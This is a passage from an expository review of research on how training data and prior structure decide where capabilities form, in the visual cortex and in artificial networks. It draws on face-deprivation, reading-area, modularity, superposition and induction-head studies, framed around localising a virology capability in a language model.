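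Gomez, Barnett and Grill-Spector (2019), in *Extensive childhood experience with Pokémon suggests eccentricity drives organization of visual cortex*, found a human case in which people looked directly at images that weren't curved. Many children in the 1990s spent hours looking at Pokémon characters on a Game Boy's small screen. The characters are blocky, so a map based on curvature should put them with other straight-edged things, but the small screen kept them in the centre of gaze. The team scanned 11 adults who had played intensively as children and 11 who had not. According to Stanford University's *Stanford researchers identify brain region activated by Pokémon characters*, the players included Gomez and Barnett.

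The players had a distinctive response to Pokémon in a fold called the occipitotemporal sulcus, and the position of the images on the retina in childhood predicted the location of this response. In the other group, the same region responded little to Pokémon and mostly to animals and words, according to Gomez's summary for TheScienceBreaker. This was a natural experiment, so nobody assigned children to play Pokémon, and no comparison group saw the same characters on a large screen.

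These two experiments are more encouraging for a developer than the compromise suggests. The maps existed first, but the properties of the images determined which part of the map each category used. If a network had a known gradient of this kind, a developer could place a capability along it by choosing or altering the data, as in Bürgin and colleagues' example of two neurons with different inputs.

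The order of learning had no visible effect within the juvenile period, but age at training did matter. In earlier work by the same laboratory, monkeys trained on letters when young developed letter patches, while monkeys given identical training as adults developed none that the scanner could detect.

### Connections that predict the reading area

A map of the visual field cannot fully explain where the reading area forms, since other nearby regions also favour the centre of gaze. The area may also form there because this patch already has the right connections.

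Researchers in Massachusetts tested this by scanning the same children at about age five, before they could read, and again at age eight. Fourteen children had usable functional scans at both ages. At eight, each had a region that responded more to words than to drawings or scrambled words. At five, the same piece of cortex responded no more to letters than to faces or made-up characters. The researchers did find a preference for letters in eight other children who could already read at five, so the method could have detected one in the non-readers.

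For 11 of the non-readers, the team also had scans from age five of the nerve fibres linking brain regions. They trained a model to predict each voxel's later response to words from its connections, and tested it each time on a child left out of the training. The predictions accounted for about 70% of the variation in the responses, after allowing for noise in the scans. On average, the predicted reading area was 1.3 millimetres from the real one. A child's own connections predicted the pattern better than the average of the other children's reading responses did, so the predictions reflected more than the area's typical position.

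The future reading area had stronger links than a neighbouring face region to parts of the left hemisphere that probably process language. *Innate connectivity patterns drive the development of the visual word form area* (Li, Osher and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar pattern in babies less than a week old. The study measured how closely activity in two regions rises and falls together while the baby rests. By that measure, language regions had stronger links to the future reading area than to adjacent visual regions that also respond most strongly to the centre of gaze.

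These findings are correlations, and nobody has altered the connections in children to see whether the reading area moves. But connections that exist a week after birth cannot be a result of learning to read. The ferret surgery did alter the wiring, and together the two sets of findings are fairly strong evidence that long-range connections help determine where in the brain a function develops.

### Face regions in people born blind

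The best evidence against the gaze explanation comes from people blind from birth. In *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity*, Ratan Murty and colleagues (2020) scanned 15 blind and 15 sighted people while they felt 3D-printed faces and other objects (described in Discover's *Face Selectivity in the Blind Brain*). In both groups, touching faces activated the lateral fusiform gyrus, where sighted people have their best-known face region.

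Other studies have found similar results. *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex* (2017) reports that 14 people born blind had category-selective responses in the same general part of the brain when they heard sounds related to faces, bodies, scenes and objects. In *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution* (2022), Arbel, Heimler and Amedi trained blind adults to recognise faces using a device that converts images into sound, and found a preference for the trained faces in the fusiform gyrus.

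People born blind have never looked directly at a face, so a habit of looking at faces cannot have determined where their face region is. Ratan Murty and colleagues suggest that long-range connections determined its location. Kanwisher, the study's senior researcher, described these connections to Medical Xpress (2020) as constraints present in the brain at birth. That is a nativist conclusion about location, but it does not require the region to contain an innate template of a face. Kanwisher also told MIT News that visual input probably plays a part in sighted people.

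Blind people have a face region, but monkeys with normal sight and no experience of faces do not, and no experiment has yet shown why. The blind participants had plenty of experience of people and may have learned about faces through touch. The tests also differed, since Arcaro and colleagues showed their monkeys pictures. Another possibility is that the monkeys' cortex specialised in other things they saw, while the same cortex in blind people had no competing images. Humans and macaques may also develop differently.

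### How well the compromise holds up

The hand, body and scene patches of the face-deprived monkeys, the reading area and the rewired ferrets all fit the claim that experience decides what develops in the brain and prior structure decides where. Other cases fit it less well.

Experience sometimes affects where in the brain a response develops. In literate people, the cortex that responds to text favours the centre of gaze even more than face regions do. In the monkeys trained by Srihasam and colleagues, the regions that responded to symbols favoured it less than face regions did. People usually read small print, while the monkeys' symbols were four centimetres high, which might explain the difference. Training also moved the response to cartoon faces. Before training, the natural face patches responded about equally to cartoon and monkey faces. Afterwards, some of those patches responded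 less to the cartoons, and a new patch next to them responded more.

The maps may not be as simple as the eccentricity account requires. In *An Eccentricity Gradient Reversal across High-Level Visual Cortex*, Daniel-Hertz, Yao and colleagues (2024) scanned 27 people and found a limb-selective region, right beside the face regions, that favours the edges of the visual field. Earlier accounts had treated that stretch of cortex as favouring the centre. The region's preference matches how people normally see limbs. But if experience can also change the map, categories are not simply assigned to fixed locations on it.

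The compromise may also be flexible enough to fit any result. If the map of the visual field fails to predict a location, its defenders can appeal to curvature, and if that fails, to connections. The compromise makes a real prediction only if they specify the property or connection in advance. The reading study came closest to doing this, because its model predicted locations in children who were not in its training data.

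More accurately, prior structure gives different places different advantages, and experience determines which of those advantages matter and how strongly categories compete for the space. So the training mix does affect location, but only if the places already differ.

### Specialisation in artificial networks

An artificial network has no genes, and researchers can control all of its training data. Two models show how specialisation can arise without anyone assigning functions to parts of the network.

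Jacobs, Jordan and Barto (1991), in *Task Decomposition Through Competition in a Modular Connectionist Architecture*, used a task inspired by the brain's partly separate pathways for recognising and locating objects. The system saw one of nine small shapes at one of nine positions on a grid. Sometimes it had to name the shape ("what") and sometimes the position ("where"). It contained several small networks, called experts, and a gate that decided how much to trust each one. If expert *i* gives the answer *yᵢ* and the gate gives it the weight *gᵢ*, with the weights adding up to 1, the system's answer is

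y = g₁y₁ + g₂y₂ + … + gₙyₙ.

The experts compete during training. When one does slightly better than the others on an example, it receives more of the training on similar examples, and the gate gives more weight to its output on them in future. A small early advantage therefore grows into a specialisation. Many modern language models use mixture-of-experts layers based on the same principle.

One expert in this system had no hidden layer, so it could only add up weighted inputs, while others had one. Position is easy to compute from a weighted sum of the grid's squares, but shape is not, because the same shape activates different squares in different positions. The expert without a hidden layer tended to win the "where" task, and a larger one won the "what" task. The data and architecture together determined where each task was learned, and a designer who understood both could have predicted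 it. If the experts had been identical, the swap argument would have applied and the seed would have determined which one won. Jacobs, Jordan and Barto also warned that a task can usually be divided in many ways, so a designer may need to restrict the experts to get the desired division.

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained VGG16, a standard image-recognition network, to identify both individual faces and types of object. The network had no separate modules, so every layer was available for both tasks. They then ranked the units by their importance for each task. Removing the highest-ranked units for either task mainly damaged performance on that task. The separation was clearer in the later layers. Other categories also separated from objects, but to varying degrees.

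Dobs and colleagues think the separation occurs because the two tasks need different features. Networks trained only on objects did poorly at identifying faces, and those trained only on faces did poorly with objects. Ablation revealed the separation, which makes the evidence stronger than a brain scan. The result supports the idea that the training mix alone can produce concentration, but it gives no control over which units in a layer end up handling faces.

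In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) repeated the face-deprivation experiment in a network by removing every image containing a face from AlexNet's training data. Unlike the monkeys, the network still developed face-selective units, although they were less specific to faces than usual. It was not significantly worse than usual at telling faces from other things or from one another. This seems to conflict with the poor face recognition that Dobs and colleagues found after training on objects alone, but identifying a large number of individuals may be a much harder test. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports face-selective units even in networks with random weights, so selectivity for faces can arise without training.

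The AlexNet result also suggests that filtering training data may not fully remove a capability. Features that a network learns from other animals and objects can be good enough for faces, so a language model trained without virology data may still be able to do some virology using features it learned from cell biology.

### Why a transformer is not a cortex

The cortex is a physical sheet in which long connections take up space and use energy, so neurons mostly connect to others nearby, and cells with similar functions tend to cluster. Inputs also reach the cortex along fixed routes, which is why the map of the visual field has the same orientation in every monkey.

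A standard transformer lacks the built-in spatial differences that guide a reading area in the brain to within a few millimetres. Neurons in an MLP layer are numbered, but the numbers don't represent positions, so neuron 412 is no closer to neuron 413 than to neuron 3,000. Each neuron can receive the layer's whole input, with no penalty for distance. The layer has no gradient from the centre of gaze to the edge, or from curves to straight lines, through which the data could influence where a capability forms. Depth is the main built-in difference between places in the network, and it is much coarser than the differences in the brain.

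A designer could add a wiring cost by giving every neuron a position and penalising long connections. If *wᵢⱼ* is the weight between neurons *i* and *j*, *dᵢⱼ* is the distance between them and λ sets the strength of the penalty, training would minimise

loss + λ Σ dᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ².

A connection over five units of distance would then be penalised five times as much as an equally strong one over a single unit. This should encourage related neurons to cluster, but the developer could not predict from the penalty alone where the virology cluster would be. If every layer is an identical square grid and the inputs are not tied to any side, turning all the grids upside down leaves the penalty unchanged, so virology could end up at the top with one random seed and at the bottom with another. To prevent this, the developer would have to make the sides different, for example by bringing certain inputs in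 at one edge, as the optic nerve does for the brain.

Gradient routing is closer to the ferret surgery, though it changes less. The surgery sent visual signals to auditory cortex, which then learned from them. Gradient routing controls only which parts of the network learn from virology text, and the text can still pass through the whole network.

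## When the training mix produces separate units and when it produces shared ones

A standard transformer layer has no built-in layout that would place a capability such as virology in a particular spot. Even without labels or reserved parts of the network, though, the training mix may influence how far capabilities separate and at what depth they sit. Capabilities that need the same steps tend to share the neurons that perform them, while noise and penalties on activity or connections tend to separate unrelated capabilities. Many experiments include both pressures, so it is easy to mistake the effect of a penalty for an effect of the data.

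### Tasks that share steps share neurons

*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024) describes recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next, trained on many small cognitive tasks. The tasks that involved remembering a position on a circle all reused the same learned mechanism. When the neurons could have only positive activity, each mechanism occupied its own cluster of neurons, and damaging a cluster impaired the tasks that depended on it. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* reports a similar result for 20 networks, each trained on five choice tasks. Four of the tasks produced largely overlapping patterns of activity. The fifth, which required memory because its options appeared in sequence, produced an almost entirely separate pattern.

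These networks separate steps of computation, which may not match the subjects a developer cares about. For example, answering virology questions probably takes many of the same steps as answering cell-biology questions.

The order of training can also matter. Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, simulated evolution by randomly changing networks and keeping those that best met a goal. According to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (2007), a constant goal usually led to non-modular networks, and even a network that started out modular soon evolved connections that made it less so. But modules appeared when the goal kept changing and each new goal combined the same sub-goals differently. For example, a network might have to report whether A differs from B *and* C differs from D, then whether A differs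 from B *or* C differs from D. Each sub-goal got its own module, and a change of goal required only quick rewiring between modules. Kashtan and Alon suggest that changing goals guide a population towards networks that are close to a good solution for every goal, and that these networks tend to be modular. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, later worked out a simplified version of the process mathematically.

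This is the most direct evidence that a schedule of tasks can produce modules, but such schedules don't always produce them. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports simulations with an alternating target in which modularity did not increase under any settings, even when only half of the target changed. Evolution by random changes is also quite unlike gradient training, so alternating virology with other subjects may not have the same effect on a language model.

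### When two variables get separate neurons

*Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most precise theory of how data affect separation. It examines when each neuron in a layer will respond to only one variable and when some will respond to a mixture.

Let *s* be the list of variables that describe an input and *z* the activities of the neurons. The theory makes four assumptions:

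- Each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant, called the bias, so z = W₁s + b₁.
- A weighted sum of the activities recovers the variables exactly, so s = W₂z + b₂.
- No neuron's activity is ever negative, and there are more neurons than variables.
- Among all the solutions that meet these requirements, the network finds the one that uses the least energy. Energy is the average of the summed squared activities, plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, where λ sets how much the weights matter.

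The bias determines whether the training mix produces separate or shared units. A neuron's bias must be large enough to keep its activity from going negative on any input in the data, and a large bias uses more energy on every input.

Suppose *s₁* measures how much virology a text contains and *s₂* how much cell biology, each on a scale of −1 (none), 0 (some) and 1 (a lot). The training data consist of eight texts. Two have a lot of both subjects, one has a lot of virology and no cell biology, and one has the reverse. Two have some virology and no cell biology, and two have the reverse. Every text contains at least one of the subjects, so the corner where both variables equal −1 is empty.

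Separate neurons for the two subjects would have activities s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1, since each variable goes down to −1. A mixed neuron would have activity s₁ + s₂ + b. The lowest value of s₁ + s₂ in the data is also −1, because no text lacks both subjects, so a bias b of 1 is enough too. If we add a ninth text, a recipe that contains neither subject, the lowest sum falls to −2 and the mixed neuron needs a bias of 2, while the separate neurons need no change.

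| Average squared activity | Eight texts | Nine texts, with the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate neurons | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| One mixed neuron | 2.5 | 4.9 |

Without the recipe, the mixed neuron uses less energy than the pair it replaces, but with the recipe it uses more. A mixed neuron isn't enough on its own, because its activity doesn't show how much came from each subject, but other neurons can supply that information. Dorrell and colleagues prove that the best solution contains some mixing if any mixed neuron uses less energy than the pair it replaces, and is fully separate otherwise.

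Their exact condition also allows for correlations. Let s̄₁ and s̄₂ be the variables with their averages subtracted, and choose each variable's sign so that its lowest value is no further from the average than its highest. With two variables, the best solution is separate if and only if, for every pair of non-zero weights *w₁* and *w₂*,

(min(w₁s̄₁ + w₂s̄₂))² + 2w₁w₂⟨s̄₁s̄₂⟩ > (w₁ min s̄₁)² + (w₂ min s̄₂)².

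The minimum is over all the texts, and the angle brackets mean an average over them. The first term is the energy used by the mixed neuron's bias, the second is the energy that correlation adds or removes, and the right-hand side is the energy used by the two separate biases. The condition does not contain λ. With equal weights of 1, the eight texts give 1 on the left and 2 on the right, so the condition fails. The nine texts give about 3.4 and 1.6, so it holds, as it does for every other pair of weights.

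The condition is always met if the data include every extreme combination of the variables, however strongly the variables are correlated. The word "range" in the title refers to this. A developer who wanted a network to store two subjects in separate units would therefore include texts with a lot of one subject and none of the other, in both directions, as well as texts with a lot of both and texts with neither. That may be hard for virology and cell biology, because nearly all virology text contains some cell biology.

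### Tests of the range theory

The proof covers only very simple networks, so Dorrell and colleagues tested its main prediction in more realistic ones. In one test, a network with a ReLU hidden layer received images with a single lit pixel. It had to output two numbers from one to nine, one for the region containing the pixel and one for the pixel's position within that region. When all combinations were equally common, each hidden neuron responded to only one of the two numbers. Removing corners of the range, such as images where both numbers were low, caused a lot of mixing, meaning that neurons responded to both numbers. Removing the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal, did not cause mixing, even though it changed the data more drastically. Correlations that left every combination possible caused some mixing, but less than removing corners did. Results were similar in a network that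 reconstructed variables from its own hidden layer and in one that learned from images of 3D scenes.

They also trained recurrent networks to keep track of an animal's position and its distance from a reward. They varied how many of the simulated rooms had rewards scattered at random and how many always had them in one of two places. As long as some rooms had random rewards, the networks used separate neurons for position and reward. When every room had fixed rewards, some combinations of position and reward became impossible, and the same neurons responded to both. This may explain why two experiments on rats reached different conclusions about whether the brain's position-tracking cells also respond to reward.

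The networks in the lit-pixel test separated the two numbers only when training penalised activity and weights and kept activity from going negative. Without those constraints, even independent variables ended up mixed. The theory therefore describes the effect of training data when training penalises activity, which language model training generally doesn't do.

Its emphasis on range also depends on assuming that the network recovers the variables perfectly. When Dorrell and colleagues let the network trade some accuracy for lower energy, very rare combinations stopped mattering. One recipe in nine texts is enough to change the best solution, but one in a billion might not be.

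Their work also shows that separate neurons can look mixed to an experimenter who doesn't know everything the network tracks. They trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron responded to just one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would have found neurons that appeared to respond to both, though those neurons responded only to the third.

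### When there are too few neurons

A language model probably has to represent many more features than it has neurons, where a feature is a property of the text, such as a mention of a virus. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, studied this by training tiny networks to compress many features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. The networks gave each of the most important features its own dimension and dropped the rest when features were common, but represented several features in the same dimension when features were rare. This sharing is called superposition.

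A small example shows why frequency matters. Suppose a network has one dimension, *h*, for two features that are each either present (1) or absent (0). It can set *h* to the first feature minus the second, then read a positive value as the first and a negative value as the second. This works unless both are present, when they cancel and the network misses both, for a squared error of 2. If each feature appears independently in 10% of texts, both appear in 1%, so the average error is 0.02. If the network instead used the dimension only for the first feature and always treated the second as absent, the average error would be 0.1. Sharing is better here, but its error grows as the features become more common or appear together more often, and is zero if they never appear together.

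On this account, features specific to virology are likely to share neurons with features of other rare subjects that seldom appear in the same texts as virology. Adding more virology to the training mix, as a share of the total, should make dedicated neurons more likely. Frequency hardly matters in the range theory, but it matters here because these networks have too few neurons and can tolerate errors.

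It may be possible to remove one capability from a network even if it shares neurons with another. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) ask whether damaging one part of a network's activity can impair one task and spare another, while damaging a different part does the opposite. They argue that superposition does not settle this, because two tasks can use all the same neurons but rely on different patterns of activity across them. A set of such patterns is called a subspace. For example, in a layer of two neurons, one task might depend only on the sum of their activities and the other only on the difference. Deleting either neuron would damage both tasks, but setting the difference to zero would affect only the second.

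### How information reaches a layer

Whether separation happens by neuron or by subspace can depend on the layer's input. In *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2024) trained networks with one hidden layer on tasks where the right answer depends on context. For example, a shopper wants a riper banana for a snack now than for a snack tomorrow.

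At one extreme, where each variable had its own dimension in the input, the hidden neurons formed groups that were each active in one context and nearly silent in the other, whether the network had to learn one task per context or many. At the other extreme, where each input unit responded only to a particular combination, such as green squares but not green circles, no such groups formed. Activity in that network had no clear structure when it learned only a few tasks, but with more tasks the activity for each context occupied its own subspace.

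The output of these networks is a weighted sum of the hidden activities. This sum can reverse a rule when the context changes only if the hidden layer has already combined the context with the other variables. Giving each context its own neurons solves the problem for any number of tasks. Other solutions usually exist, but Johnston and Fusi calculate that they quickly become rarer as the number of tasks grows. When the input already contains the combinations, a weighted sum can solve the tasks directly, so there is less need to divide the neurons by context.

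*When and why modular representations emerge* (Johnston and Fusi, 2026), the revised version of this work, reports that separate groups of units help a network learn related tasks quickly, while less organised activity helps with unrelated ones. However, a developer can't easily use the finding about inputs to control where a language model stores virology, because the input to a middle layer is the output of the layers below, which training also determines.

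### The same data with different networks

The clearest way to find out what the data contribute is to keep them fixed and change something else. Saha and colleagues changed the activation function in recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU whose output is always positive, and others used tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. They then compared two tasks with no steps in common: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and judging which of two stimuli is stronger.

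In the softplus networks, 74% of neurons specialised in one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in the tanh networks. Saha and colleagues also scored how selectively ablation could damage each task, with higher scores for cleaner separation. Ablating neurons scored 0.59 in the softplus networks and zero in the tanh networks, but ablating subspaces of the tanh networks scored between 0.37 and 0.47. The two tasks were partly separate in both kinds of network, but no choice of neurons to delete would have cleanly removed one task from the tanh networks.

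The starting weights also matter. Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) found in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* that the spread of the initial weights, which the developer chooses, determined how networks arranged their activity for context-dependent tasks.

### What noise and penalties add

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) provides the best test of whether separable data are enough to produce separate units. The network had four inputs, three hidden layers of 32 neurons and four outputs. Each output depended on only one input, through its own random curve, and the inputs varied independently over their full range. These data were close to ideal for separation, yet ordinary training produced networks that mixed the four inputs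 and then unmixed them.

Adding random noise to the neurons separated the four tasks only when the noise grew with a neuron's activity. Qian and colleagues show that, in a network with one hidden layer, noise of a constant size is equivalent to penalising the sum of the squared outgoing weights. Mixing signals by rotating them among the neurons leaves this sum unchanged, so the penalty does not favour keeping them apart. With noise that grows with activity, the equivalent penalty multiplies each neuron's squared outgoing weights by a power of its activity, so mixing increases the penalty. Adding this penalty directly also produced separation, though much less with tanh neurons than with ReLU-like ones. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also separated the tasks, because switching off a very active neuron causes a larger disturbance.

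With the penalty in place, the data determined how deep in the network the signals mixed. When the task required combining two of the inputs before applying the curves, the network did so in the first layer and kept the signals separate afterwards. In another version, the task required combining two of the results after the curves, and the network combined them only in the last layer.

The number of examples the penalty needed for separation grew exponentially with the number of independent tasks, because a network needs enough nearby examples that differ in an input to learn that an output does not depend on that input. This could be a serious obstacle for a broad corpus with thousands of subjects.

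Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) found in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* that a penalty can also have different effects on different layers. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 ReLU neurons to calculate a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from the same two binary numbers, with 30 training runs for each setting. They penalized the absolute size of the weights, which drives many of them to zero.

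To score separation, they measured how much each weight mattered to each task. If *p₁* to *p₅* are the shares of a weight's importance that belong to the five tasks, its score is

(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄² + p₅² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5).

A weight's score is 1 if it matters to only one task, 0.375 if it matters equally to two, and 0 if it matters equally to all five. A layer's score is the average of its weights' scores, with important weights counting more.

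Without the penalty, the median scores for the connections into the three hidden layers were 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28. A mild penalty raised the second and third to 0.44 and 0.48, and a stronger one raised the third to 0.88. The first layer remained much less specialised. Shi and colleagues suggest that early layers compute features that several tasks need, and that later layers make the tasks easier to tell apart, which lets the penalty separate them. A penalty on squared weights produced much less separation in the later layers.

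They also tried making one task count five times as much in training. Emphasising ab improved all five tasks and enlarged the parts of the network used for most of them. Emphasising a + b made the tasks worse on average, including a + b itself. The favoured task therefore didn't consistently take over more of the network at the expense of the others. This experiment changed the loss rather than the number of examples, but it suggests that giving virology more weight in training would have unpredictable effects on where it is stored.

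Weight decay also penalises squared weights, so neither experiment gives much reason to think it would separate capabilities. A developer could add a more effective penalty, but that still would not assign virology to a particular place. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* describes the penalty that comes closest to doing so. The designer divides a layer into blocks in advance, but competition during training determines which block handles which images. The penalty is lower when the network uses one block per image and uses all the blocks about equally. Images from related classes, such as different breeds of dog, went to the same block about three times as often as chance would predict, and accuracy stayed within roughly one percentage point of normal.

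### Separation in ordinary language models

Large language models show a fair amount of separation even without these penalties. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, it used gradients to estimate which 0.1% of the MLP neurons mattered most. The sets for two tasks overlapped by 12.9% on average if the tasks were in the same domain and by 3.0% if they were not. Ablating one task's neurons lowered accuracy by 25.9% on average on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

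Shared vocabulary could explain some of this pattern, since social tasks mention people and physical tasks mention objects. But GPT-2, an older model, represents the meanings of such words and still cannot do the reasoning tasks. It separated language from everything else, but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. Han and colleagues take this as evidence that the separation comes with the ability to do the tasks.

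They also point out that nothing in these models' training penalises the number of active neurons, so the separation must have some other cause, plausibly the data. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (Lufkin, Saxe and Grant, 2025) shows in a much simpler case that data alone can make neurons selective without such a penalty. Neurons in that study came to respond to either one small stretch of the input or all of it, depending on how the individual input values were distributed, even when the correlations between values were similar. However, Han and colleagues did not train models on different mixes, so their results can't show how much of the separation is due to the data. The small networks in the penalty experiments also failed a stricter test. Qian and colleagues looked for completely separate connections, whereas Han and colleagues compared only the most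 important neurons.

The pattern of overlap between tasks was similar in all six models. The most important neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers, and only language also had many in the early layers. The degree of separation and the rough depth therefore seem fairly repeatable, but because of the swap argument, the training mix cannot determine which neurons within a layer a domain uses. Deleting whole layers to remove one domain would not help much, since losing the middle-to-late layers would damage every kind of reasoning. Virology is also much closer to cell biology than arithmetic is to social reasoning, so virology and cell biology may overlap at least as much as tasks within a single domain do.

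## Choosing data to make a circuit form, and predicting where it appears

Unlike Han and colleagues, other researchers have varied the training mix to study its effect on the induction head, which copies patterns from earlier in a text. Induction heads form early in training, even in very small models, and are simple to test for. A research group can therefore train dozens of models on different data and record whether, when, and where induction heads form. This is close to the easiest possible case, so if nobody can predict where an induction head will form, there is little hope of predicting where a model will store its virology capabilities.

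### How an induction head works

Suppose a text mentions "Keldan fever", an invented disease, and the word "Keldan" comes up again a few sentences later. A model could not have learned this name in training, but it can still predict "fever" by copying the word that followed "Keldan" the first time.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that this takes two steps. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each word to the word before it and copies information forward, so the position of "fever" records that "Keldan" came just before. In a later layer, the induction head compares the second "Keldan" with these records, attends to the position whose record matches, and raises the probability of the word there, "fever". A single layer is not enough, because nothing links the second "Keldan" to "fever" until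 the previous-token head has added that record.

In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), a later paper from the same group, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues tested whether every part of this circuit is necessary. They trained a tiny two-layer model and deleted everything it had learned except three operations: attending to the previous token, matching, and copying the result to the output. Accuracy on the copying task fell only from 77% to 75%. When they also deleted any one of the three, accuracy fell to 5% or less.

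The circuit only works if the induction head is in a later layer than the previous-token head. In a two-layer model, this determines which layer each head is in, but in a 40-layer model it leaves 780 possible pairs of layers.

### Which data produce induction heads

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained small models with two layers of eight attention heads. Much like Xu, they scored each head by the share of its attention that goes to the correct earlier token.

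They varied two properties of the training text. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token. Reliability is the chance that the same token follows as before. If "Keldan" recurs ten times and "fever" comes next in seven of them, the reliability for that pair is 0.7. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text with realistic word-pair statistics, each with a different combination of frequency and reliability, and found a fairly clear boundary between the combinations that produced induction heads and those that did not. Their fitted curve for the boundary is

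reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378.

On this curve, the best head in the model should score 0.5 out of 1. The reliability needed to reach that score is about 0.37 if 10% of tokens are repeats and about 0.89 if only 1% are.

Reliability matters more than frequency, even when the number of repeated pairs stays the same. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, 9% of tokens completed a repeated pair, and induction heads formed. Swapping the two values also gave 9%, but no induction heads formed, presumably because copying would then be wrong nine times out of ten.

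Repetition alone is not enough to produce induction heads. A further experiment used fully artificial text, and in some of it the next token did not depend on the current one, apart from the repeats that the researchers imposed. Models trained on that text formed no induction heads by the main measure, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9, although other measures showed partial signs of them. Other properties of the text mattered only near the boundary. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, only one of nine kinds of text produced induction heads. In that text, a few tokens were very common and most were rare, as in natural language, and tokens fell into categories whose members behaved alike.

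Real text gave similar results. When only 30% of the passages in the training data contained a repeated pair, the heads did not form. They also failed to form when the model could read at most 16 tokens at a time, which leaves little room for repetition.

### When they appear

Aoyama and colleagues also found that they could predict when the heads would start to form from two settings that a developer chooses before training. The batch size, *B*, is the number of passages the model processes before each weight update, and the context size, *C*, is the number of tokens in each passage. If *N* is the number of tokens the model has processed when induction heads begin to emerge, then

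N = T · B^0.63 · C^0.38, where T = e^13.26 ≈ 574,000.

For a batch size of 16 and a context size of 1,024, B^0.63 is about 5.74 and C^0.38 is about 13.9, so *N* is about 46 million tokens. Each update uses 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tokens, so this is about 2,800 updates. With a batch size of 512, the heads should begin to emerge after about 780 updates, but the model would have processed about 407 million tokens by then because each update is larger.

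The predictions correlate with the observed values at r = 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Adding model size to the formula did not improve it. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to most of these same models, which slightly inflates the correlation. When they fitted it to four fifths of the models and tested it on the rest, it still explained between 77% and 93% of the variation. For six combinations of settings, they trained two more models with new seeds, and the emergence points were close together each time.

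Increasing the share of passages with repeated pairs had no significant effect on when the heads began to form, but it made them strengthen faster once they had begun and made them stronger in the end.

The formula may not apply to other kinds of task. In 2025, Muşat and colleagues proved that the time an induction head takes to form in their toy model grows with the square of the context length. In Aoyama and colleagues' models, however, a longer context reduced the number of updates needed. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another recall experiment. A longer passage of ordinary text gives the model more tokens to learn from in each update and more repeated pairs, which seems to outweigh the added difficulty of finding the right earlier token. In the toy model, each sequence taught only one prediction whatever its length, so a longer context only made the task harder.

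The timing also depends on how emergence is defined. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from many points in training. In most of the models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens. For Pythia's batch and context sizes, the formula gives about 820 million tokens. Aoyama and colleagues date emergence from when the score starts to climb, which may explain much of the gap.

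These results let a developer predict roughly when induction heads will form, but the formula doesn't predict which layers or heads will be involved. It also describes a skill that helps predict almost any text. Virology knowledge helps with only a small fraction of a typical training set, so when a model learns it presumably depends much more on how often the subject comes up.

### Removing and adding influential examples

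To find out which documents in a real training set encourage a particular head, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimate how much each one changes the head's score. If *g* is the gradient of the loss on a document with respect to the head's weights, and *p* is the gradient of the head's score with respect to the same weights, the document's influence is

−gᵀH⁻¹p,

where *H* describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Ignoring *H*, suppose the head has just two weights, and learning from the document would move them by 0.2 and −0.1. If the score rises by 3 for each unit of the first weight and by 1 for each unit of the second, the document's influence is 0.2 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.5.

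They calculated this for every training sample in the period when induction heads form, in Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters. The top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence. Many of the highest-ranked samples were LaTeX (the code behind scientific documents), XML (a format for structured data), program code or database entries. Some were nonsense, such as the same four letters repeated. These samples all contained a lot of repetition, which fits the findings about frequency and reliability.

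A high influence score is only a prediction, so Chen and colleagues tested it by retraining the models on altered data. In some runs they stopped the model from learning from the high-influence samples, which were never more than 10% of the total. In others they added extra copies of those samples. Removing the samples delayed or weakened the heads during this period, and adding copies made them form sooner. Removing or adding the same number of random samples had almost no effect. The results were similar for previous-token heads.

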